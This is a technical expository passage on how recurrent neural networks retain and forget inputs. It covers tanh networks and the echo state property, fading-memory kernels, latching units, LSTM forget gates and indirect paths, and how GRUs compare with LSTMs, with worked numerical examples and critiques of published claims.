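Yildiz and colleagues consider the norm condition too restrictive for practice, because a network that meets it forgets its input very quickly. Under a weaker condition, a tanh network still forgets its starting state for every input if there is a diagonal matrix D with ‖D W D⁻¹‖ < 1. In a linear network, the change of coordinates that brings the norm below 1 may mix the units, but here D can only rescale each unit separately because tanh acts on each unit separately. Symmetric matrices, triangular matrices and matrices without negative entries all meet this condition when their spectral radius is below 1. A tanh network with the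 triangular matrix from the previous section (entries 0.9, 0.9 and 5) therefore also forgets its starting state, even though the matrix has a norm of 5.16.

### What forgetting means

Forgetting has several definitions for a nonlinear network. They became important in practice with echo state networks, the subject of Jaeger (2001), *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*. Training adjusts only the readout of such a network and leaves its random recurrent weights fixed. The method works only if the network's state depends on the inputs and not on the arbitrary initial state.

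Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Echoes of the Past*, put the competing definitions into a common notation.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| State forgetting | Two copies that start in different states and receive the same inputs converge |
| Input forgetting | Two copies with different input histories converge once they receive the same inputs |
| Echo state property | Each infinitely long input history fits exactly one sequence of states |
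| Fading memory | A small change to the input history changes the states only a little, and changes in the distant past count as small |

Fading memory is a form of continuity, so it depends on how we measure the distance between two histories. One suitable distance caps each difference between inputs at 1 and weights the difference at lag k by 2⁻ᵏ. Two histories that agree on the last n inputs are then at most 2⁻ⁿ apart, however much their earlier inputs differ.

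Researchers long treated these properties as interchangeable, partly because earlier proofs derived all of them from contraction. Those proofs didn't show whether one property implies another without contraction. Ortega and Rossmannek prove that several of these implications hold under compactness conditions, which roughly require a set to be bounded and to include its limits. If the set of possible state histories is compact, the echo state property implies fading memory. It also implies that the starting state loses its influence on the present as the start moves further into the past. If the set of input sequences is also compact, this influence fades uniformly, meaning that after any given number of steps, one bound on the remaining difference covers all inputs and starting states.

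A tanh network always meets the condition on states, because its units stay between −1 and 1. It also meets the condition on inputs if they come from a fixed, closed and bounded range. The echo state property is then enough for state forgetting, input forgetting and fading memory, even if W doesn't contract.

State forgetting does not by itself guarantee the echo state property. Ortega and Rossmannek describe a system that ignores its input and squares its state, a number between 0 and 1, where 0 and 1 count as the same point on a circle. Every starting state converges to 0, so the system has state forgetting. But the state takes 10 steps to fall below one half from 0.999 and 20 steps from 0.999999, so no single bound covers all starting states. Every state also has a complete past, which can be recovered by taking repeated square roots. The same input history is therefore compatible with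 many state histories, and the echo state property fails. In 2010, Jaeger corrected a flawed definition in his original report. According to Yildiz and colleagues, the version based on forward convergence was too weak, and the corrected one requires a bound that holds for all input sequences at once.

### A kernel as an upper bound

None of these properties specifies a rate, and a network that takes a million steps to forget satisfies them as well as one that takes three. Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues (2026), in *State-space fading memory*, add a rate for systems in continuous time. They define a memory kernel as a continuous function κ of the lag that lies between 0 and 1, never increases and approaches 0. In the notation used here, with input x, state h and output y, a system has fading memory with kernel κ if any two runs a and b satisfy

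```
|yₐ(t) − y_b(t)| ≤ β(|hₐ(0) − h_b(0)|, t)
                   + γ( sup over s ≤ t of  κ(t − s) · |xₐ(s) − x_b(s)| )
```

The function β limits the effect of different starting states and goes to zero over time. The function γ is zero at zero and increases from there. The kernel discounts each input difference by its age, and only the largest discounted difference counts.

This kernel is an upper bound, so the system may forget much faster than the kernel decays. It differs from what Song calls a memory kernel, which is the list of weights itself. The simplest example is a low-pass filter, τ·dy/dt = −y + x, in which the weight of an old input falls as e^(−Δt/τ). The inequality that Bainier and colleagues give for this filter uses the kernel e^(−Δt/2τ), which has twice the half-life because half of the exponential decay is used to bound the sum over all past inputs. At a lag of 10τ, the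 kernel is at 0.7% of its initial value and the true weight is at 0.005%. Any slower kernel would also satisfy the inequality, so a slow kernel isn't evidence of a long memory.

Control theorists have many tests for a related property, incremental input-to-state stability. It requires the distance between two runs to stay below the sum of a fading term for the starting states and an increasing function of the largest input difference so far. This bound counts an old input difference as fully as a recent one. Bainier and colleagues prove that the property still implies a bound that discounts older differences, provided the inputs share a common bound and the starting states come from a compact set. They construct a measure of the distance between two runs that decays exponentially, apart from a term added at each moment by the current input difference. Summing these terms over time discounts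 each one exponentially by its age. The proof gives an explicit kernel, which they describe as conservative.

For bounded inputs that change at a limited speed, the result implies that a linear system with enough state components, followed by a fixed nonlinear readout, can approximate the nonlinear system as closely as desired. So in such systems, the nonlinearity adds no kind of memory that a large linear state lacks.

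### A unit that keeps a sign

The unit hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) from the first section has no such kernel. The table extends that example to other inputs, each again followed by zeros.

| Input at step 1 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.95 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
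| 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The state retains an input's sign, whether positive or negative, but the effect of differences in input size fades quickly. Inputs of 1 and 2 leave states that differ by 0.20 after one step, 0.009 after three and 0.00000003 after ten.

Both outcomes follow from the average slopes in Lₜ. For a small difference near the positive resting state, the slope is 0.083, so each step multiplies the difference by 2 × 0.083 ≈ 0.17. Between the two resting states, tanh rises from −0.957 to 0.957 while its argument rises from −1.915 to 1.915, an average slope of exactly one half. Each step therefore multiplies that difference by 2 × 0.5 = 1, and reversing the sign of the first input still changes the state by 1.9 after ten steps, even though the derivative is practically zero by then.

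Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, call this kind of storage latching, in which definite bits of information stay in the state for a long time. In their analysis, the same single unit has two stable resting states for any weight above 1, and inputs below a critical size can't change the sign of its state, however long they continue.

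We can calculate the critical size. A constant input of −c lowers the positive resting state, which vanishes once c is so large that the curve tanh(wh − c) only just touches the line through all points where the new state equals the old one. At the point of contact the slope w(1 − h²) equals 1, which gives

```
c = √(w(w − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/w)
```

For w = 2, c is 0.53. Varying inputs that stay above −0.53 can't push the state lower than a constant −0.53 would, because the new state increases with both the old state and the input. A run of −0.5s lowers the state from 0.96 to 0.80, and the state recovers when the run ends. A run of −0.6s turns the state negative at the twelfth step. A single input must be below −1.91 to turn the state negative in one step.

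| Weight w | Resting states | Critical input c | Factor on a small difference per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | ±0.71 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 3 | ±0.99 | 1.30 | 0.03 |

A larger weight makes the stored sign more robust but makes the derivative shorter-lived. Bengio and colleagues prove more generally that while a system stays robustly latched, the derivative of its state with respect to an earlier state goes to zero, which also makes such storage hard to learn by gradient descent. They also give a formula for the safe input size in any latching system. For the unit with w = 2, the formula guarantees safety only up to about 0.30, and the actual limit is almost twice that.

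The robustness takes time to develop. After an input of 0.1, the state is at 0.10, where the Jacobian is close to 2, and an input of −0.3 at the next step moves it permanently to the negative resting state. If the −0.3 arrives ten steps later instead, it has no lasting effect. *Credit Assignment through Time* explains more generally that where the norm of the Jacobian exceeds 1, small perturbations grow exponentially and can destroy the stored information. Even a settled unit is robust only to bounded noise, since Gaussian noise will eventually produce a large enough push to dislodge it.

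### The price of latching

A latched unit holds one bit. It can't count inputs, because two inputs of 1 leave it in practically the same state as one. A later input of −2 completely overwrites the stored sign. How long the unit retains an input therefore depends on the inputs that follow and can't be described as a function of the lag alone.

More units store more bits, so a network of 200 separate latching units can hold any of 2²⁰⁰ combinations of signs. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, built a recurrent cell on this principle, with units that connect only to themselves. They report strong improvements on time series that require very long memory.

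When the units hold patterns jointly, the limit is much tighter. In *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks*, Goto, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 tanh units whose connections stored random patterns as resting states. Without gates, the network could hold up to about 130 patterns, or 0.13 per unit. Above that, the state typically lingered near a pattern for a while, then drifted away. They then gave each unit a gate that could stop its updates completely. Each pattern's single resting state became a cluster of resting states, and where the network settled depended on where it had started. A unit that doesn't update can keep any value, so gating removes latching's restriction to a few values.

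### When linearising is informative

Linearising a network means replacing it with its Jacobian at one point. For the unit with w = 2, the Jacobian at zero is 2, so in the linear approximation a disturbance doubles at every step, forever. At the positive resting state the Jacobian is 0.17, so a disturbance soon vanishes. Both approximations are accurate for small disturbances near their own points, but you can't tell from either that the unit has two stable resting states.

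The Jacobian's errors can be small near a resting state. If we lower the state from 0.957 by 0.1, the Jacobian predicts that 0.017 of the shift will remain after one step, and 0.020 actually remains. If we lower it by 1, the state passes zero and settles at −0.957 instead of returning to 0.957.

At least the Jacobian at zero gives a warning here, because it exceeds 1. Yildiz and colleagues constructed a network of two units without any such warning:

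```
W = |   0      10  |
    | −0.012   1.1 |
```

The recurrent matrix has a spectral radius of 0.977, so a linear network with this matrix eventually forgets every input. The tanh network with zero input has three stable resting states: the origin, (0.999, 0.438) and (−0.999, −0.438). The effect of an input that raises the second unit from 0 to 0.05 fades, but an input that raises it to 0.2 sends the network to (0.999, 0.438), where it stays.

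The cause is saturation. The second unit has a weight of 1.1 on itself and would grow on its own. The first unit counteracts this growth by receiving 10 times the second unit's value and feeding back −0.012 times its own output. Since tanh caps the first unit's output at 1, this feedback can never exceed 0.012 in magnitude, which is too weak for larger states. Saturation shrinks every row of the Jacobian, but shrinking a stabilising row can make the network remember longer. No rescaling of the two units can bring the norm of the weight matrix W below 1. Singh and Raman list rescaling W to a spectral radius below 1 as a special case of their norm condition, but this network is a counterexample.

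Such networks may be uncommon among large random ones. *The spectral radius remains a valid indicator of the echo state property* reports a large-scale experiment on large networks with zero input and zero bias, and concludes that the usual rule still works for them. But trained weight matrices aren't random, so the finding is weaker evidence for trained networks.

The linearised analysis can also underestimate forgetting. With a constant input of 1, which exceeds the critical 0.53, the unit with w = 2 loses its negative resting state and settles at 0.995 from any start. Yildiz and colleagues argue that random inputs between −2 and 2 would have a similar effect on networks with a range of spectral radii above 1. Exceptions such as an all-zero input sequence are possible but have probability zero. They therefore propose defining the echo state property relative to a given random input process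 and requiring it to hold with probability one. Under that definition, a network that latches under weak inputs can forget under strong ones without any change to its weights.

If all eigenvalues of the Jacobian at a resting state are below 1 in absolute value, the state returns after a small enough disturbance. Linearising around the resting state then gives the late rate of decay, which is set by the largest of these absolute values, although a non-normal Jacobian can amplify the disturbance first. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the higher-order terms determine whether and how fast the disturbance decays. When the inputs keep changing, the state has no fixed point to linearise around, and the decay of a small disturbance depends on the product of Jacobians along the path the state takes.

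Even that product of derivatives can't show whether there is another stable state far away. A direct test is to start copies of the network in very different states, feed them the same typical inputs and check whether their states converge. If they don't, the network can retain information in a way that the derivatives along its path don't reveal.

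## How long does an LSTM hold an input?

An LSTM's cell state is a sum of the values written to it, each multiplied by every later forget gate. By step t, the value written at step k, iₖ ⊙ c̃ₖ, has been multiplied by fₜ ⊙ fₜ₋₁ ⊙ … ⊙ fₖ₊₁. Su and Kuo compare this product with Wⁿ, which multiplies an input from n steps earlier in the linear simple RNN.

The product of forget-gate values scales each component separately by a factor between 0 and 1, so unlike Wⁿ it can't flip a stored value's sign, move it to another component or make it grow before it decays. It is also more flexible, because the factors can change at each step, while Wⁿ applies the same matrix every time.

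### Half-lives for a constant gate

A forget gate has the value f = σ(a), where the pre-activation a is the weighted sum inside the sigmoid. If a stays constant, a fraction fⁿ of the written value remains after n steps, and the half-life is ln 2 / ln(1 + e⁻ᵃ) steps.

| Pre-activation a | Forget gate f | Half-life in steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | practically nothing | practically nothing |
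| 1 | 0.73 | 2.2 | practically nothing | practically nothing |
| 3 | 0.953 | 14 | 0.8% | practically nothing |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 103 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | about 15,000 | 99.5% | 96% |

Once the forget gate's pre-activation reaches about 3, each additional unit multiplies the half-life by roughly 2.7. A modest increase in the gate's bias can therefore greatly lengthen the cell's memory.

Lim and Yoon (2026), in *Naju*, solve the same relation for the gate value. Their model is a linear recurrence with separate forget and input gates, like those of an LSTM. To keep a fraction ρ of a value for L steps, a constant forget gate must be at least ρ^(1/L). Keeping half of a value for 1,000 steps takes a gate of 0.9993, or a pre-activation of 7.3. Keeping half for 10,000 steps takes a pre-activation of 9.6, which is only 2.3 higher for a lag ten times as long.

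### One closed gate

In practice, a forget gate's value varies from step to step. The fraction of a stored value that remains is the product of the gate's values, so a single small one can erase most of what was stored. Suppose a component's forget gate has a pre-activation of 5 for 100 steps, which leaves 51% of the stored value. If the pre-activation then drops to −5 for one step, the gate falls to 0.0067 and only 0.34% remains. At a pre-activation of 5, the same loss would have taken another 746 steps.

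The average gate value doesn't show this. Over the 101 steps it is 0.984, and a constant gate at that level would have left 19%. The average of ln f is the right summary, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A plot showing that a trained network's forget gates are near 1 most of the time is therefore weak evidence of a long memory, unless it also shows how often they close.

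### Is the decay inevitable?

Su and Kuo write that the memory responses of the LSTM "diminish inevitably" as the lag grows, whatever the parameters. The product of the forget gates does shrink at each step, since a sigmoid never reaches 1, but it need not approach zero. If the gates are 1 − 1/k² for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on, the product approaches one half, so the cell always keeps at least half of the value. The pre-activations in this example grow without limit, though slowly, reaching 13.8 at k = 1,000.

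Lim and Yoon rule out such cases by requiring the pre-activations to stay below some fixed number A. Each gate is then at most σ(A), and a value shrinks at least as fast as σ(A)ⁿ. They point out that finite pre-activations alone don't guarantee this rate.

An LSTM meets the condition whenever its inputs are bounded, because the components of h lie between −1 and 1. A forget gate's pre-activation is then at most the sum of its absolute recurrent weights, plus the largest possible contribution from the input and the bias. So the direct path, which runs through the forget gates alone, decays at least exponentially, but the guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. With 200 recurrent weights of size 0.1 and no contribution from the input or bias, the pre-activation is at most 20, which allows a half-life of 336 million steps.

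On a computer, rounding can stop the direct path from decaying at all. In single precision, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 above a pre-activation of about 17. In coarser formats, this happens at lower pre-activations. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the largest number below 1 is 0.996. With a gate stored in that format, the direct path either has a half-life of at most 177 steps or doesn't decay.

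Calling the decay "inevitable" is thus correct for exact arithmetic and bounded inputs, but whether the decay matters depends on its rate. With the forget gate's pre-activation held at 10, the cell loses about 2% of a stored value over 500 steps, while at 1 it loses half in just over two steps.

### Can an LSTM always outlast a simple RNN?

Su and Kuo also claim that for every simple RNN, there is an LSTM with a longer memory. As the section on linear RNNs noted, this holds if ‖W‖ < 1, but so does the reverse, that for every LSTM there is a simple RNN with a longer memory.

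The LSTM's forget gate has zero weights on h and x, and its bias b is chosen so that σ(b) is slightly above the spectral norm ‖W‖. The bias is about 4.6 for a norm of 0.99 and about 6.9 for a norm of 0.999.

A simple RNN with W = w·I can also hold an input longer than an LSTM's direct path. Bounded inputs keep the LSTM's forget gates at or below some f̄ < 1, and the simple RNN decays more slowly if w is between f̄ and 1. For example, if the forget gates' pre-activations never exceed 10, at most 64% of a value remains on the direct path after 10,000 steps, while a simple RNN with w = 0.99997 retains 74%.

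No single LSTM therefore outlasts every simple RNN, although Su and Kuo's wording could suggest that one does. Without the assumption on the norm, some simple RNNs hold an input at least as long as any LSTM can, because an orthogonal W preserves the magnitude of every contribution and a latching tanh unit can keep a sign indefinitely.

A linear simple RNN can't change its rate of decay in response to the input. With w = 0.999, it retains 37% of an input after 1,000 steps. If an unrelated sequence then begins, the old input still takes about 4,600 steps from its arrival to fall to 1%. An LSTM can hold its forget gate at 0.999 during the sequence and lower it to 0.01 at the end marker, which cuts the stored value by 99% in one step. It can also do this in some components and leave others unchanged. A tanh RNN can forget faster under strong inputs, but only by saturating its units, which also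 changes the values they pass on.

Lim and Yoon tested both abilities with artificial tasks, training models on sequences of 512 elements and testing them on sequences of 2,048. In one task, the model had to recall a fact stated once before long stretches of padding. In the other, it had to report the latest of several values for the same item. Naju scored 99% on recall and 89% on updating. RetNet, whose rate of decay is fixed, scored 30% and 50%. Adaptive decay alone doesn't ensure high scores, since HGRN, which also has input-dependent gates, scored 6% and 8%. The models also differ in other ways, such as the size of their states, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates.

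### The path outside the gate product

The product of forget gates is only part of the derivative of a later cell state with respect to an earlier one. It accounts for the path through the cell state c alone, but c also affects the output h, which helps determine the next step's gates and candidate.

Differentiating the LSTM equations from the first section gives four matrices:

```
Fₜ = diag(fₜ)
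Kₜ = diag(cₜ₋₁ ⊙ fₜ ⊙ (1 − fₜ)) W_f
   + diag(c̃ₜ ⊙ iₜ ⊙ (1 − iₜ)) W_i
   + diag(iₜ ⊙ (1 − c̃ₜ²)) W_c
Sₜ = diag(oₜ ⊙ (1 − tanh²(cₜ)))
Rₜ = diag(tanh(cₜ) ⊙ oₜ ⊙ (1 − oₜ)) W_o
```

Fₜ is the effect of the old cell state on the new one through the forget gate. Kₜ is the effect of the old output on the new cell state, and its three terms correspond to the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate. Sₜ is the effect of the new cell state on the new output, and Rₜ is the effect of the old output on the new one through the output gate. Together they form the Jacobian of the pair (c, h):

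```
Jₜ = |  Fₜ        Kₜ       |
     | Sₜ Fₜ   Sₜ Kₜ + Rₜ  |
```

Multiplying the Jacobians of two successive steps shows where the gate product falls short. The derivative of cₜ₊₁ with respect to cₜ₋₁, with hₜ₋₁ held constant, is

```
Fₜ₊₁ Fₜ  +  Kₜ₊₁ Sₜ Fₜ
```

The first term is the direct path. The second is an indirect path, on which the value reaches the output at step t and returns to the cell state one step later. There is always one direct path, but the number of indirect paths grows rapidly with the lag. Only the indirect paths pass through the recurrent weight matrices, so only they can mix components, reverse signs or amplify a value.

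### When the indirect path matters

For an LSTM with one component and an output gate that doesn't depend on h, each step multiplies a small change in c by fₜ + kₜsₜ₋₁, where k and s are the single entries of K and S. A positive indirect term kₜsₜ₋₁ lengthens the memory, and a slightly negative one shortens it.

Suppose an LSTM cell receives no input, its forget gate is 0.95, and its input and output gates are both 0.5. If only the candidate depends on h, with recurrent weight w_c, the indirect term through h is 0.25·w_c near c = 0.

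| Weight w_c | Indirect term | Factor per step | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.10 | 0.85 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 13.5 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 23 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 1.05 | none: small values grow |

The forget gate has the same value in every row, so a reader looking only at a plot of the gate would infer a half-life of 13.5 steps for every row. But in the last row, a small value grows until tanh saturates, and the cell keeps the sign of that value.

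A stronger example has a forget gate of only 0.5. With the input and output gates practically fully open and w_c = 2, the update without further input is

```
cₜ = 0.5·cₜ₋₁ + tanh(2·tanh(cₜ₋₁))
```

A state of 0.76 rises to 1.24, 1.55 and 1.73, then settles at 1.915. A negative state of the same size settles at −1.915. The cell therefore keeps the sign of the first input indefinitely, even though the product of forget gates falls to 0.1% after ten steps. It latches in the same way as the tanh unit with weight 2, and its output settles at the same value, 0.957. Near either resting state, each step multiplies a small difference by 0.51, so the derivative also fades and, like the gate product, does not show that the sign is retained.

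When an LSTM is holding a value, the gate product is a good approximation unless the recurrent weights are large. The forget gate is near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the factors f(1 − f), i(1 − i) and i in Kₜ are all small. With forget and input gate pre-activations of 5 and −5, each factor is below 0.007. The approximation is least reliable while the cell is writing new values or its gates are half open. A guarantee that the whole LSTM forgets must therefore limit the recurrent weights as well as the forget gates.

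*h-detach* (Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) makes the same split, separating the LSTM's training gradient into a part that flows through the cell state and a part that flows through h. The part through h grows with the recurrent weights. Over many steps, it contains products of many weights, which can become large enough to swamp the cell-state part. This need not happen, because larger weights also tend to push the gates towards 0 or 1, where their slopes are small.

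Kanuparthi and colleagues respond by randomly blocking the gradient through h during training, but the finished network runs as an ordinary LSTM. They trained networks to reproduce a list of symbols after a delay of 100 steps, then tested them on longer delays.

| Delay in the test | Ordinary training | Gradient through h blocked with probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 65% | 91% |
| 400 | 48% | 78% |
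| 1,000 | 29% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 15% | 42% |

The equations are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the learned weights. This difference fits the idea that the direct path carries long memories more reliably, but we can't tell from accuracy alone which path the trained networks used. Blocking the gradient with probability 0.5 gave smaller gains, with 75% correct at a delay of 200 and 25% at 5,000.

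A more direct test removes the indirect path from the cell. In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy and colleagues trained versions in which the gates and the candidate depend only on the current input. This makes K zero, so the gate product is the exact derivative of the cell state. On a standard English text-prediction test, this change raised the larger model's perplexity, an error measure for which lower is better, from 78.8 to 82.9. Removing the gates instead, which leaves a simple RNN, raised it to 126.1. In English-to-German translation, the score fell from 38.2 to 37.0 without the indirect path and to 26.5 without the gates.

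Removing h only from the candidate while leaving it in the gates improved the perplexity to 76.0. So for these language tasks, the indirect path adds little, and most of what it adds seems to come through the gates. However, the translation model stacked several LSTM layers, so its upper gates still received some history from the layers below. The tasks also don't test very long lags.

### The original cell had no forget gate

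The cell that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced had an input gate and an output gate but no forget gate:

```
cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ
```

"Long Short-Term Memory" derives the LSTM's memory cell from a requirement on training. For an error signal to pass back through a single self-connected unit without growing or shrinking, the slope of the unit's activation function times its weight on itself must equal 1. This can hold for all inputs only if the unit is linear, so the paper uses a linear unit with a self-weight fixed at 1, called the constant error carrousel. An input gate protects the stored value from irrelevant inputs, and an output gate keeps the stored value from disturbing the rest of the network.

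On the direct path, this cell has an infinite half-life. In the hardest version of one experiment, the network received one of two symbols near the start, followed by at least 1,000 random distractors, and had to output at the end which of the two it had received. A network with two of these memory cells solved the task. The often-quoted figure of more than 1,000 steps for the LSTM matches these experiments, so it isn't evidence about a cell with a forget gate below 1.

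The original LSTM cell could already forget, but only through the indirect path, whose terms Hochreiter and Schmidhuber give in an appendix. Their training algorithm set these terms to zero in the gradient, which made the derivative exactly 1, but the path remained in the running network. In a few runs with the full gradient, they found no significant difference, which they attributed to error signals vanishing quickly outside the carrousel. They mention that a negative connection from a cell's output back to its input lets the LSTM learn to decay, which is the case in the first row of the table above.

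Without a forget gate, the cell state is a running total that keeps every write at full strength, and it drifts if the writes are mostly positive or mostly negative. Writes of 0.01 per step add up to 10 after 1,000 steps. The tanh applied to the state is almost flat at that value, so removing any one write would change the output by less than one ten-billionth.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reduced early drift by starting the input gates close to zero. In their experiments, they also reset the network after every sequence, so drift couldn't build up across sequences. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) tested continual versions of the benchmark problems. The standard LSTM and the other algorithms they tried failed, but an LSTM with forget gates, which let the network learn when to reset itself, solved the problems easily.

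A forget gate also limits how far the state can drift. With f = 0.99, writes of 0.01 per step approach a total of 1 instead of growing forever. Lim and Yoon prove more generally that if the gates never exceed ρ and no write exceeds M, the state can't stay above M/(1 − ρ). An LSTM writes at most 1 per step in each component, so a gate of at most 0.99 limits the state to 100. A value takes about 1/(1 − f) steps to fall to 37%, so slower decay also allows larger drift.

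Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018) later studied an LSTM whose only gate is the forget gate. Their paper, *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, cites earlier research that ranks this gate among the most important.

### Counting in the cell state

The running total that causes drift also lets the cell count. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (Ackerman and Cybenko, 2020) describes a construction by Weiss and colleagues in which the forget and input gates are set to 1, so a candidate of 1 adds one to the cell state and a candidate of −1 subtracts one. If the cell starts at zero, adds one for each a and subtracts one for each b, its final state is zero exactly when the string has as many a's as b's.

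Simple RNNs with tanh and GRUs can't count without limit in this way. Their state lies between −1 and 1, and at finite precision that range holds only a finite number of distinct values. Ackerman and Cybenko report a result by Merrill for networks whose weights grow without limit, so that every gate becomes exactly 0 or 1. Simple RNNs and GRUs can then recognise only regular languages, those that a machine with a finite number of states can recognise. LSTMs can also recognise some languages that require counters.

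Decay disrupts counting much sooner than it disrupts storage. Suppose a cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, and its forget and input gates both have a pre-activation of 10. After 100 a's followed by 100 b's, the state should be 0 but is −0.45, because the a's are older and have decayed more. After 200 of each, it is −1.8, equivalent to about two extra b's. The count is therefore unreliable after 400 steps, even though the half-life is about 15,000. With pre-activations of 5, the error is −0.63 after ten of each.

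When the forget gate rounds to exactly 1, this error disappears. In single precision, the cell can then count in steps of one up to 16,777,216, after which adding 1 no longer changes the state. The output is much less precise, since tanh(c) rounds to exactly 1 for every count of 10 or more. The rest of the network can't distinguish a count of 40 from one of 50, but it can detect when the count returns to zero.

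Training may not find these hand-built solutions. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber warn that gradient-based methods can't in practice learn to count time steps precisely. They write that an LSTM can easily distinguish a signal 3 steps ago from one 11 steps ago, but that distinguishing 99 steps from 100 seems to require an additional counting mechanism.

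## Does a GRU remember differently from an LSTM?

An LSTM has one gate for keeping old content and another for writing new content. A GRU uses a single update gate, z, for both, multiplying the old state by z and the candidate by 1 − z. Su and Kuo nevertheless conclude, from a simplified GRU, that the two cells remember in essentially the same way.

### A GRU without feedback

The simplification sets W_z, W_r and W_h to zero. These are the three matrices that feed the old state into the gates and the candidate. What remains is

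```
zₜ = σ(U_z xₜ + b_z)
h̃ₜ = tanh(U_h xₜ + b_h)
hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ h̃ₜ
```

The gate and the candidate now depend only on the current input, so the state unrolls into a sum. If it starts at zero,

```
hₜ = Σₖ (zₜ ⊙ zₜ₋₁ ⊙ … ⊙ zₖ₊₁) ⊙ (1 − zₖ) ⊙ h̃ₖ
```

This has the same form as the LSTM's sum, with update gates in place of forget gates and 1 − zₖ in place of the input gate. Su and Kuo infer that there is "no fundamental difference between GRU and LSTM", citing three performance comparisons without a clear winner, by Greff and colleagues, Karpathy and colleagues, and Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues. The last of these, *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014), compares networks of roughly equal parameter counts trained to predict music and raw speech. The table gives their errors on test data (negative log-probability, so lower is better).

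| Data | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham (music) | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.20 |
| JSB Chorales (music) | 9.10 | 8.54 | 8.67 |
| MuseData (music) | 6.23 | 5.99 | 6.23 |
| Piano-midi (music) | 9.03 | 8.82 | 9.03 |
| Speech, 500 steps | 6.44 | 3.59 | 2.70 |
| Speech, 8,000 steps | 7.62 | 0.88 | 1.26 |

The GRU and the LSTM each score best on one of the speech datasets, and on music the simple RNN scores about as well as either. Similar scores are weak evidence that two cells remember alike, because a task may not require the ability in which they differ. A GRU also has fewer parameters per unit, so the speech comparison used 227 units for the GRUs and 195 for the LSTMs to keep the total parameters similar.

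Su and Kuo's own experiments show larger gaps, some favoring the LSTM and others the GRU. In one dependency-parsing test, the LSTM attached 37.9% of words correctly and the GRU 16.9%. With a different network design, the LSTM scored 29.4% and the GRU 36.5%. They did not tune the settings for each model, so these gaps may come from training rather than from the cells.

A later experiment in the same paper fits poorly with this simplification. Su and Kuo removed the old output from the LSTM's gates and candidate, but left the GRU out of the test because it "inherently demands" the old state, even though they had set that dependence to zero to compare the two cells.

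### What the simplification leaves out

Differentiating the full GRU equations gives the Jacobian

```
Jₜ = diag(zₜ)
   + diag((hₜ₋₁ − h̃ₜ) ⊙ zₜ ⊙ (1 − zₜ)) W_z
   + diag((1 − zₜ) ⊙ (1 − h̃ₜ²)) W_h [ diag(rₜ) + diag(hₜ₋₁ ⊙ rₜ ⊙ (1 − rₜ)) W_r ]
```

The first line is the direct path, the only part Su and Kuo's version keeps. The second line is the old state's effect on the update gate. The third is its effect on the candidate, both directly and through the reset gate. When W_h is zero, the reset gate has no effect.

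Every dropped term contains the factor 1 − z, so the indirect path shrinks as the update gate approaches 1. That might seem to make it negligible in a cell that is holding a value. But the loss on the direct path is also 1 − z per step, so the two shrink together. For a GRU with one component, constant gates, no input and a state near zero, each step multiplies the state by

```
z + (1 − z)·r·w_h  =  1 − (1 − z)(1 − r·w_h)
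```

where w_h is the single entry of W_h. The table uses z = 0.99 and r = 0.5.

| Weight w_h | Factor per step | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.98 | 34 |
| 0 (simplified GRU) | 0.99 | 69 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 138 |
| 1.8 | 0.999 | 693 |
| 4 | 1.01 | none: small values grow |

The product of update gates is the same in every row. Moving z closer to 1 would lengthen all the half-lives but leave the ratios between them almost unchanged. An LSTM can suppress the path through its candidate separately, by closing its input gate.

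In the last row the state grows until it equals its own candidate, where h = tanh(2h), or ±0.957. These are also the resting states of the simple tanh unit with weight 2, so this GRU latches too. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) point out in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* that the update gate z does not affect where a GRU can rest, only how it responds to disturbances around those points. Near ±0.957 a small difference is multiplied by 0.992 each step, which gives a half-life of 83 steps. The simple tanh unit multiplies the same difference by 0.17. The GRU therefore keeps the sign of an input indefinitely and its size for a moderately long time.

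The reset gate can switch this latching off. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.2, r·w_h falls from 2 to 0.8, and the stored value fades towards zero with a half-life that approaches 346 steps. The simplified GRU can't latch, because its memory always decays at least exponentially for bounded inputs.

### One gate for writing and keeping

The simplified sum also contains a difference that Su and Kuo don't discuss. An LSTM sets its input gate iₖ independently of its forget gate, whereas a GRU uses the same gate zₖ to control how much old state it keeps and, through the factor 1 − zₖ, how much new content it adds. Chung and colleagues had already described this link.

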